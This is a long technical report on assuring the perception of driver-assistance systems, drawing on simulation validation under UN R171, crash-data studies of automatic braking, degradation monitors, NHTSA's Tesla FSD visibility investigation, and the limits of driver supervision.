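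Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by staging the same scenario on a track and in the simulator. They should compare what the detector reports at each moment as well as whether the car stops. The car may stop in both tests even though the simulated detector found the pedestrian ten metres earlier, a difference that would matter at a higher speed.

UN Regulation 171, which UNECE wrote for Level 2 systems, makes this kind of check a condition of using simulation as evidence. Its Annex 5 asks the manufacturer to show five things:

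- what the simulator can represent, and what it leaves out
- how closely its results match measurements from the real world
- whether its code and input data are sound
- whether the people who use it have the right training
- whether it suits the particular conditions and tests for which the manufacturer wants to use it

The manufacturer must record the simulator's versions and where its data came from, test how sensitive the results are to each input, and state how much uncertainty remains. Simulated tests should include a safety margin to cover that uncertainty. For instance, track tests might show that the real car starts to brake up to 0.2 seconds later than the simulated one. At 50 km/h, it would then travel up to 2.8 metres further before braking, so a simulated stop with two metres to spare would not count as a pass.

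Under Annex 5, the manufacturer proposes and justifies its own accuracy requirements, because the annex sets no general limit on the error. ISO/PAS 8800 takes much the same approach for a detector. Good agreement in the scenarios that engineers compared doesn't guarantee agreement in others. For example, a simulator checked in dry daylight may be badly wrong in rain. The regulation therefore combines simulation with an audit, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale.

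### What crash records show

Crash records avoid the problem of realism because they involve real cars, drivers and weather. The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. The partnership's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives its latest estimates for automatic braking. Nine manufacturers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The researchers matched these vehicles with police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million had been in crashes.

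The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a substitute for distance. A car's own braking system should have little effect on these crashes, and cars that drive more should have more of them. If cars with automatic braking hit another vehicle from behind 100 times and were hit from behind 200 times, while cars without it had 150 crashes of each kind, the ratios would be 0.5 and 1. Automatic braking would then appear to halve the rate at which cars hit another vehicle from behind.

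The actual figures, after adjustments for factors such as weather and the driver's age, were as follows.

| Crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All rear-end crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Rear-end crashes with a fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Frontal crashes that injured a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| The same, with a fatal or serious injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

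The rear-end result agrees with other work. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that a study by General Motors and the University of Michigan found a 57% reduction in injury crashes for GM cars with automatic braking. The benefit for pedestrians is much less certain. IIHS estimates it at 27%, three times the PARTS estimate, although the two organizations studied different cars and crashes.

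### Could something else explain the benefit?

Cars with automatic braking are newer on average, and newer cars also crash less for other reasons. By 2020 so few new cars lacked the system that PARTS had no good comparison group. It therefore measured how much crash rates improved among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019, assumed that this trend continued, and subtracted it from the results for later models. If other safety features improved faster after 2019, the estimate overstates the benefit of automatic braking.

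The control crashes could also bias the estimate. If automatic braking makes cars stop more suddenly, other vehicles may run into them more often, and those impacts would be counted as a sign of extra driving. If equipped cars suffered 5% more rear impacts for this reason, the true reduction in rear-end crashes would be about 47% instead of 49%, and the additional impacts would not be counted as a harm.

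PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) provides a check on this, using the mileage of individual cars in two vehicle classes. NHTSA's *PARTS* gives the reduction in rear-end crashes as 50% with mileage and 48% with the usual method. If automatic braking had caused many more rear impacts, the mileage figure should have been clearly lower. A reduction of about half is therefore probably close to the truth, at least for those classes.

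The researchers knew whether a car left the factory with automatic braking but not whether the system was on at the time of the crash, which would make the systems look worse than they are. They also combined systems with different sensors and software, so the 49% figure does not measure any particular detector, and a manufacturer with an unusually poor system could still cite it.

### Averages that hide a failure

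PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) examines the conditions in which automatic braking helps less. The researchers took 495,253 rear-end crashes and calculated what share of the striking cars had the system in each condition. If the system works less well on ice, equipped cars should make up a larger share of the striking cars there. Their share was larger on ice and snow, on curves and among older drivers. PARTS had earlier estimated that the system reduced crashes by 52% for drivers under 25 and by 35% for those aged 75 or over.

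As PARTS points out, these are associations and don't identify a cause. On ice, for example, the detector may work perfectly while the tyres cannot grip. For pedestrians, the study found no significant effect of light, but it had only 7,447 crashes, so this is weak evidence that the systems work equally well at night. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* reports that the benefit disappears on unlit roads.

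An average crash reduction can fail to show that a system doesn't work in rarer conditions. Imagine 1,000 crashes in which cars without automatic braking hit pedestrians, 20 of whom are wearing reflective strips. If the system prevents 30% of the other 980 crashes and none of the 20, the overall reduction is 29.4%. Even if drivers rely on the system so much that they hit twice as many people in reflective strips, the reduction is still 27.4%. The PARTS study could not detect that two-point difference, because its confidence interval for pedestrian crashes is nearly ten percentage points wide. The study also had no data on clothing.

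A manufacturer can reasonably cite PARTS as evidence that automatic braking prevents many rear-end crashes in American traffic. But to claim that its own car brakes for road workers at night, it has to test the car's current software at night with a dummy in road workers' clothing.

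## Can a car tell when its perception has become unreliable?

However thoroughly a manufacturer tests a car, some owner will drive it into thicker fog than the tests covered. Hawkins's stop-sign detector met its target only up to a certain level of haze, so a car that relies on it must also recognise when the haze exceeds that level. Engineers use the term degradation detection for a system's recognition that its own sensing has become unreliable. If the car detects the problem in time, it can slow down, warn the driver or switch a function off before a perception error causes harm.

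### Image-quality checks

The simplest monitors examine the camera image before the detector uses it. Software can count pixels at maximum brightness (a sign of glare), measure how sharp the edges are (condensation blurs them), and look for patches that stay the same while the car moves (probably dirt). It can also estimate visibility, because fog reduces contrast in a predictable way. If visibility is the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast, then at any other distance:

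share of contrast left = 0.05^(distance ÷ visibility)

When visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast and one 80 metres away keeps 9%. Engineers can test the detector at those contrasts and set a visibility below which the car must slow down or hand control to the driver.

An image-quality measurement over the whole image can miss a problem in a small but important patch. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 50 metres away is about 10 pixels wide and 34 high, or 0.02% of a two-megapixel image. Glare could hide that person and leave nearly all other pixels unaffected. Checking each region separately helps, but no image-quality check can reveal that the detector has made a mistake on a sharp image.

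### Calibrated confidence

A detector attaches a confidence score to each detection, and low scores could serve as a warning. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Engineers measure miscalibration with the **expected calibration error**. They group detections by confidence, take the absolute difference between each group's average confidence and its share of correct detections, and average these differences, weighted by group size. Here is an example with 1,000 detections.

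| Detections | Average confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 95% | 558 (93%) | 2 points |
| 300 | 80% | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
| 100 | 60% | 40 (40%) | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.2 percentage points. This detector is overconfident in every group, as neural networks often are. A common remedy, temperature scaling, converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant fitted on separate data, and converts the result back to a score. With a constant of 1.5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.88. The ranking of the detections stays the same, so the detector makes the same mistakes, but its scores more accurately reflect the chance of a mistake.

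A detector can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular conditions. Suppose that 500 of the 600 most confident detections came from daytime images and 490 of those were correct, while 68 of the 100 from night images were correct. The difference between confidence and accuracy for the whole group is still two points, but at night the detector is right only 68% of the time when its confidence is 95%. Calibration also doesn't account for pedestrians the detector never reports, because they have no confidence score.

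### Ensembles

Another approach is to train several networks on the same task, usually from different random starting values, and measure how much their outputs differ. If five networks give a possible pedestrian probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the average is 0.55, and the wide spread suggests that the training data contained too few similar images. Collecting more of them may help. If all five networks output 0.55, the average is the same, but their agreement suggests that the image itself is ambiguous.

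Five networks need about five times the computation of one, which is a serious burden for a car's computer. A less demanding version runs one network several times with different parts randomly switched off. In both versions, the predictions usually come from training on the same images and labels. If those images include nobody in a wheelchair, the predictions may all agree that there is no pedestrian when a wheelchair user is ahead. Comparing predictions also reveals little when glare has removed the pedestrian from the image they are all based on.

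### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can measure how much an image differs from the training data. In one method, a network learns to compress training images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image is a warning. Another method compares the values the detector computes internally for a new image with those for the training images.

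SMIRK checks for unusual images and discards whatever looks unfamiliar. This removed most of the false detections, but it also made SMIRK miss the road worker in many images where the detector had correctly found him.

An unfamiliar image is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the detector is wrong. The right response depends on the function. A car that steers itself can slow down and alert the driver when it encounters something unfamiliar. An emergency-braking system has no such mild option, because braking hard for every unfamiliar object would bring back ghost braking.

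### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate a range that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate. Suppose engineers want a range that contains a pedestrian's true distance at least 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled pedestrians kept out of training, calculate the detector's distance error for each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The 90th is 3.2 metres. When the detector estimates that a new pedestrian is 40 metres away, the software gives the distance as 36.8 to 43.2 metres, and the car can plan for the shorter distance.

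The guarantee follows from counting. If the new pedestrian comes from the same conditions as the other 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and so of being no larger than 3.2 metres. For n examples and a permitted error rate α, engineers use the error at this place in the ranking:

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

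The calculation needs no knowledge of how the detector works. A poor detector simply gets wide ranges.

The guarantee requires **exchangeability**, which means that the old examples and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. If all 99 pedestrians in the old examples appeared in clear weather and the car is now in fog, the guarantee no longer holds. Consecutive images of one person also violate the assumption, so engineers should use only one image from each encounter.

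The 90% is also an average over all conditions. If one encounter in ten happens at night, the range could contain the true value 94% of the time by day and 54% at night and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can calculate a separate range for a condition such as night, but only if they have thought of that condition and have enough examples of it. Stricter guarantees also require more data. An error rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 examples, and one in a million requires at least 999,999.

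A car can use the method to detect degradation as it drives. As the car approaches a parked vehicle, later measurements show whether its first distance estimate was right. If far more than one in ten of the true distances fall outside their predicted ranges, conditions have probably changed. The check comes too late for the first few objects, and it does not cover objects that the car never detects.

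### Cross-checks between sensors

A second kind of sensor can reveal what the first has missed. Glare does not affect radar, for example, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect a camera. If the radar tracks a vehicle 60 metres ahead for two seconds and the camera detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. The car may be unable to determine which, but the disagreement is a reason to slow down or warn the driver.

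The comparison is only as reliable as the weaker sensor in those conditions. For instance, the golf cart's camera check on its radar targets was far less reliable in the evening, when it was most needed.

Manufacturers often justify a second sensor by multiplying failure rates. If a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million:

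0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a shared cause that affects both at once. The joint rate is then:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051

That is 51 in a million, about 50 times higher, and shared causes account for 50 of the 51. Halving the misses specific to each sensor would barely change the total, while cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% would reduce it to about 11 in a million. Engineers should look for what the sensors have in common, such as a power supply, a clock, a layer of wet snow, ageing, or software that combines their outputs. Training data can also be a shared cause. If people label the radar data from the camera images, they may leave the same dark figure out of both.

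Two sensors reduce missed objects the most when the car acts on a detection from either one, but the car then also acts on the false detections of both. If each sensor gives one false detection in 1,000, together they give almost two in 1,000. If the car waits until both sensors agree, as the golf cart did, it acts on fewer false detections but misses any object that either sensor misses.

### The Tesla visibility investigation

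In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. As part of the change, it developed degradation detection software and sent it to new and existing cars. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether this software works in cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's Level 2 system.

The case began on 28 November 2023, when a Tesla Model Y using FSD hit and killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona highway. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, she had left her car to help direct traffic in sun glare after an earlier crash. Her family settled a lawsuit against Tesla in June 2026 on undisclosed terms. Tesla had reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an update to the degradation detection software the next day.

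NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, based on four crashes. The evaluation's closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports about 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document for that analysis, which has the same title and year, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six more recent incidents for review.

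In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A car with only cameras can treat losing track of a vehicle that has not left the lane as a sign that its perception may be unreliable, but this check cannot work if the cameras never detected the vehicle.

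Tesla's analysis indicated that the updated software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which is weaker than saying it might have prevented them. The analysis implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate inquiry into late crash reports, Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

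Poor labels matter particularly for this kind of failure, because if the software does not recognise glare, the car may store no record of it. A search for visibility warnings would then miss the crashes in which the monitor failed, so nine is best read as a minimum.

NHTSA has to carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency typically finishes such an analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027 in this case. By early December 2026, NHTSA had neither closed the case nor announced a recall.

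### What evidence a monitor needs

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is a useful guide to what a safety case for any degradation monitor should contain. Its most important questions concern time. For each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, and for each level of severity, Tesla must give the interval between:

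- the moment something first obscures the view and the moment the system recognises it
- that recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- the first detection of the condition and any alert to the driver
- the alert and the disengagement

Tesla also has to describe any braking or steering before the system disengages. These intervals determine whether a monitor is useful. By a rough calculation, a driver travelling at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 117 metres to stop. If the monitor takes two seconds to recognise glare and another half-second to sound an alert, the car covers a further 78 metres. The driver can then avoid a stopped vehicle only if the glare begins when the car is at least 195 metres away from it. An alert one second before impact would leave only 31 metres, but the car would need 70 metres to stop even if the driver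 braked instantly.

The letter also requests the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances show when the monitor should act. If fog reduces the detection distance for a stopped car to 60 metres, a car travelling faster than 104 km/h cannot stop in time at 7 m/s², even if it brakes immediately. The monitor should detect that fog well before the detector's output becomes useless.

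NHTSA names two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, Tesla must say how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contain, where it set the threshold, and how many alarms and non-alarms were correct and how many were wrong. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough, because if 1% of the test images show poor visibility, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

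A manufacturer will find it hard to identify every condition the system cannot recognise, but these conditions matter for the ODD. If the car cannot recognise airborne dust, for example, the safety case cannot assume that FSD will hand over to the driver in a dust storm.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including the details of individual crashes, to 23 September, but kept the August deadline for the question about timing. NHTSA had published none of the answers by early December.

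### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla says that its cameras cope with glare and that radar made perception worse. When a financial analyst asked about sun glare, fog and dust in April 2025, chief executive Elon Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera" (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). Cameras normally pass their raw measurements of light through a processor that produces a viewable picture. Musk said that this step washes out the image and adds noise, and that Tesla bypasses it with "direct photon counting". According to Musk, a Tesla can drive almost straight at the sun and probably sees slightly better in fog than the average person.

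The claim about glare is plausible up to a point. A sensor may record 4,096 levels of brightness where an ordinary picture keeps 256, so the raw data can preserve detail that the picture loses. But once the sun drives a pixel to its maximum, no detail remains to recover. Fog and dust scatter much of the light from an object before it reaches the lens, so bypassing a processor cannot recover that light.

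NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind photon counting, a list of the cars that have it, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. In its July letter, the agency also quotes a post in which Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether this implies more capability than the system has.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's argument that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. The argument has some merit, because a radar that often reports phantom obstacles forces the software either to brake for them or to ignore the radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Musk also conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such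 radar existed at the time. Electrek disputes this and says such radar is now common. Complaints about the 2021 and 2022 models show that ghost braking continued after Tesla removed radar.

Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" earlier in the investigation. The agency thinks it bears on what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the related emails and test records. Electrek expects the document to show that radar detects what cameras miss. That may be right, but the document is not public, and its title is weak evidence of what it contains.

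### Shared weaknesses and false alarms

A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector can fail in the same conditions. Suppose the detector fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the monitor recognises 90% of poor images in tests. If the monitor's misses were independent of the detector's failures, the detector would fail without a warning once in 10,000 encounters. But the monitor may recognise the problem in only half of the encounters where the detector fails, perhaps because both were trained on data with little airborne dust. Failures without a warning would then occur once in 2,000 encounters. Developers should therefore measure how often the monitor gives a warning when the detector fails, as well as how often it recognises fog or glare.

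A car can predict some camera problems from information that does not depend on the camera. It can use the time, its position and its heading to calculate whether the sun is low and straight ahead, and so anticipate glare before it reaches the end of a tunnel. A local weather report can warn of fog, though less precisely.

A more sensitive monitor catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A monitor that detects 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others gives the driver about one genuine warning and 20 false ones in 17 hours. Drivers soon learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to one in the same period, but the monitor might then detect only 60% of the dangerous minutes.

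Manufacturers can also make the alert less intrusive, at the risk that drivers overlook it. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. It has also asked how many genuine detections were lost with each software change meant to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility.

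## How much of the safety case can rest on the driver?

If the car misses an obstacle and alerts the driver too late or not at all, the driver is the last protection. UN Regulation 171, which sets the approval rules for Level 2 systems, explicitly relies on the driver. In its introduction, UNECE acknowledges that such systems may not follow every country's traffic rules, and says the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this".

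A safety case can rest partly on the driver, because people understand situations that no training set contained and can brake or steer at any moment. In the Tesla braking inquiry, drivers usually cancelled the needless slowdowns by pressing the accelerator. But the driver has to be paying attention when the error occurs and have enough time to act. Controllability ratings under ISO 26262 assume a driver who is fit to drive and follows the rules, and long periods of supervision put that assumption in doubt.

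### Why better software can mean worse supervision

The risk from uncaught errors depends on two rates:

uncaught errors per hour = system errors per hour × share the driver fails to catch

| System errors | Share the driver fails to catch | Uncaught errors |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1% | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 10% | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 20% | 1 per 50,000 hours |

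The software in the second row is ten times better than in the first, but the risk is the same, and in the third row it is twice as high. A manufacturer that measured the drivers' 1% miss rate with the old software and applied it to the new version would predict one uncaught error per million hours. The actual rate would be ten times higher in the second row and twenty times higher in the third.

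The share can rise because drivers adjust to what they experience. Someone who uses the system for 300 hours a year would meet an error about every three years at the first rate and every 33 years at the second, and it is hard to stay alert for an error that rare. UNECE also warns in the regulation that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less over time.

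The system's error rate and the driver's miss rate also tend to rise together, because low sun, fog and darkness make it harder for both the camera and the driver to see. Suppose 90% of the system's errors happen in clear conditions, where the driver misses 1% of them, and the other 10% happen in glare, where the driver misses 30%. The driver then misses 3.9% of all errors, and about three-quarters of those missed errors happen in glare. A trial held only in clear conditions would measure a miss rate of 1%.

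### How a car checks that the driver is attentive

The older method uses a sensor in the steering column to measure torque, the twisting force on the wheel. A hand on the rim usually pulls it slightly to one side, but a light hand may produce too little torque, so the car warns an attentive driver. A driver reading a phone with one hand on the wheel passes the check, and a weight hung from the rim can also satisfy it. Some cars instead have a touch sensor in the rim, which detects a light hand, but a driver reading a phone can still pass.

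The newer method uses a camera that faces the driver, often with infrared light to work at night. Software finds the face and eyes, estimates where the driver is looking, and checks whether it is a relevant area such as the road ahead or a mirror. This software is usually learned, so it too can produce missed and false detections, for instance when the driver wears sunglasses. A manufacturer that relies on the driver therefore has a second learned component to assure.

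Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The films don't show how common sleeping drivers are, since nobody knows how many drivers the people filming passed. The films are still a concern, because closed eyes ought to be one of the easier signs for a camera to recognise.

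### What studies of drivers have found

If supervision worked well, cars with Level 2 systems might be expected to crash less than similar cars without them. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), looked for this effect in insurance claims and police-reported crashes involving Nissan and BMW models. In 2024 they reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond the effect of features such as automatic emergency braking. As in the PARTS study, the records generally don't show whether the system was on, so they could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) makes a similar point about the crash-avoidance equipment that EU law already requires.

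Another IIHS study from 2024 shows how drivers adapt to reminders. Fourteen people each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's basic Level 2 system, and received 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated fell by 64%.

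The drivers had mostly learned how to satisfy the monitor. As the weeks passed, they looked away, did other things and took their hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each warning. They also let go of the wheel sooner after a warning stopped. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that attention was improving. The sample was small, so the percentages may not apply to drivers in general.

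A driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 people in three test-track experiments in a car with highly reliable assistance. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the assistance did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. The researchers conclude that these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

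ISO 26262 rates a situation as difficult to control if fewer than 90% of drivers can usually avoid harm. By that measure, 72% is a poor result, although some drivers may have been less cautious on a track than on a road.

In most experiments on takeover time, an alarm tells the driver to take over, which is easier than recognizing the need without one. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or another device took longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator without any emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

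At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres in 2.7 seconds. Average response times are the wrong figure for a safety case, since the drivers who respond most slowly are the ones who crash. When a Level 2 system misses an obstacle, it usually gives no alarm, so the driver must first notice that the car is not responding.

To prove that drivers catch 99% of errors, a manufacturer would need about 300 drivers to face the error and all of them to avoid harm, by the 3/n rule. Each driver could take part only once, because someone who has already seen the system fail will be watching for another failure. The result would apply to people who had used the system for as long as the test lasted, which is rarely the months or years over which trust builds up.

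### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half of them, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

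NHTSA found that in 59 crashes the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. At 70 mph a car travels 156 metres in five seconds, and a driver needs about 117 metres to stop. Most drivers nevertheless braked or steered very late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that drivers could use freely.

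In December 2023, while the case was still open, Tesla recalled just over two million US cars. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from highways, and introduced a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes in updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

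In its defence, Tesla says that Autopilot requires an attentive driver, tells drivers so, and makes driving safer when they use it properly. The company reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2024, and one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it. But people use Autopilot mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving, so the comparison makes Autopilot look much safer than it is. NHTSA's file has the opposite weakness because it contains only crashes and cannot show how many errors drivers caught.

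### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and the company said no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

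In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge declined to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed.

One jury's division of blame shows that a manufacturer can be liable for a crash even when the driver was plainly negligent, but it does not measure how reliable drivers are. The safety case also has to separate the driver's legal responsibility from the protection that the driver's supervision provides in practice. McGee was legally responsible for supervising the car, but that did not protect Benavides Leon once McGee looked down.

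### The warning sequence in UN Regulation 171

Since September 2024, UN Regulation 171 has required Level 2 systems approved under it to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. UNECE sets a deadline for each response when the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h. The limits for a driver who looks away and does not look back are as follows.

| Time since looking away | Latest required response | Distance travelled at 130 km/h |
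|---:|---|---:|
| 5 seconds | Request to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Stronger warning with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Instruction to take control | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | The car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

The system must ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel within five seconds of letting go, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. It must make a stronger request within another ten seconds, and the car must begin to stop no more than ten seconds after that. Manufacturers can make the system intervene sooner. If the car has to begin stopping in this way more than once in a trip, the system must stay unavailable until the car is next started.

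The sequence can deal with a driver who has fallen asleep, but it is too slow for most sudden errors. At 130 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 147 metres to stop. If the driver looks away 180 metres before a stationary car that the system has missed, the collision comes at about the same time as the first warning.

The regulation also lets manufacturers count a driver as attentive again after their gaze returns for as little as 0.2 seconds, if that is enough for the situation. It requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away but doesn't specify how.

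UNECE acknowledges that monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", that is, whether the driver's mind is elsewhere. The 21 drivers who hit the object on the test track were looking at it, so a gaze monitor would not have warned them.

### The dispute over hands-off driving

In 2026 UNECE widened what Level 2 systems may do. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the new rules let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere, including in cities.

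Supporters can point out that hands on the wheel are a poor sign of attention, as the IIHS study found, and that a camera checks attention more directly. The amendments also strengthen driver monitoring and require manufacturers to report safety-critical events, according to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026). Hands-off driving is not new in Europe either, since BMW and Ford already have approvals for it on motorways, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

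RDW has also given provisional approval to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and says that using it correctly makes a positive contribution to road safety. Correct use requires the driver to be attentive throughout, and a safety case would have to show that drivers are. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) challenges RDW's safety claim and argues that Tesla's system appears to go beyond even the new amendments. RDW says the European and US versions are not comparable. If so, neither the crashes under investigation in the United States nor Tesla's American mileage is much evidence about the European version.

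ETSC's main objection is that people are bad at watching a capable machine for long periods and then intervening in a split second. ETSC's *Briefing* adds that drivers with their hands off the wheel are likely to become overconfident, pay less attention and react more slowly. At motorway speed, a car travels 18 metres in the half second it takes to get a hand back on the wheel. The test-track experiment supports ETSC's point that looking at the road does not guarantee readiness. However, the drivers in that experiment had their hands on the wheel, so it gives no reason to think that keeping them there would solve the problem.

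Norway also stated a reservation when the responsible working party adopted the draft in January 2026, according to the meeting minutes in UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. This answer explains the frequent amendments but gives no evidence about safety. The chair of the working party said it would welcome data from all delegations.

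UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* confirms that the countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement adopted the amendments that month. The amendments are not yet in force. Members have six months to object, so the earliest realistic date is around January 2027. A separate proposal, UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), would extend hands-off driving under the previous version to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. The working party sent it to a vote in November 2026, after Norway asked what safety benefit the new road category would bring.

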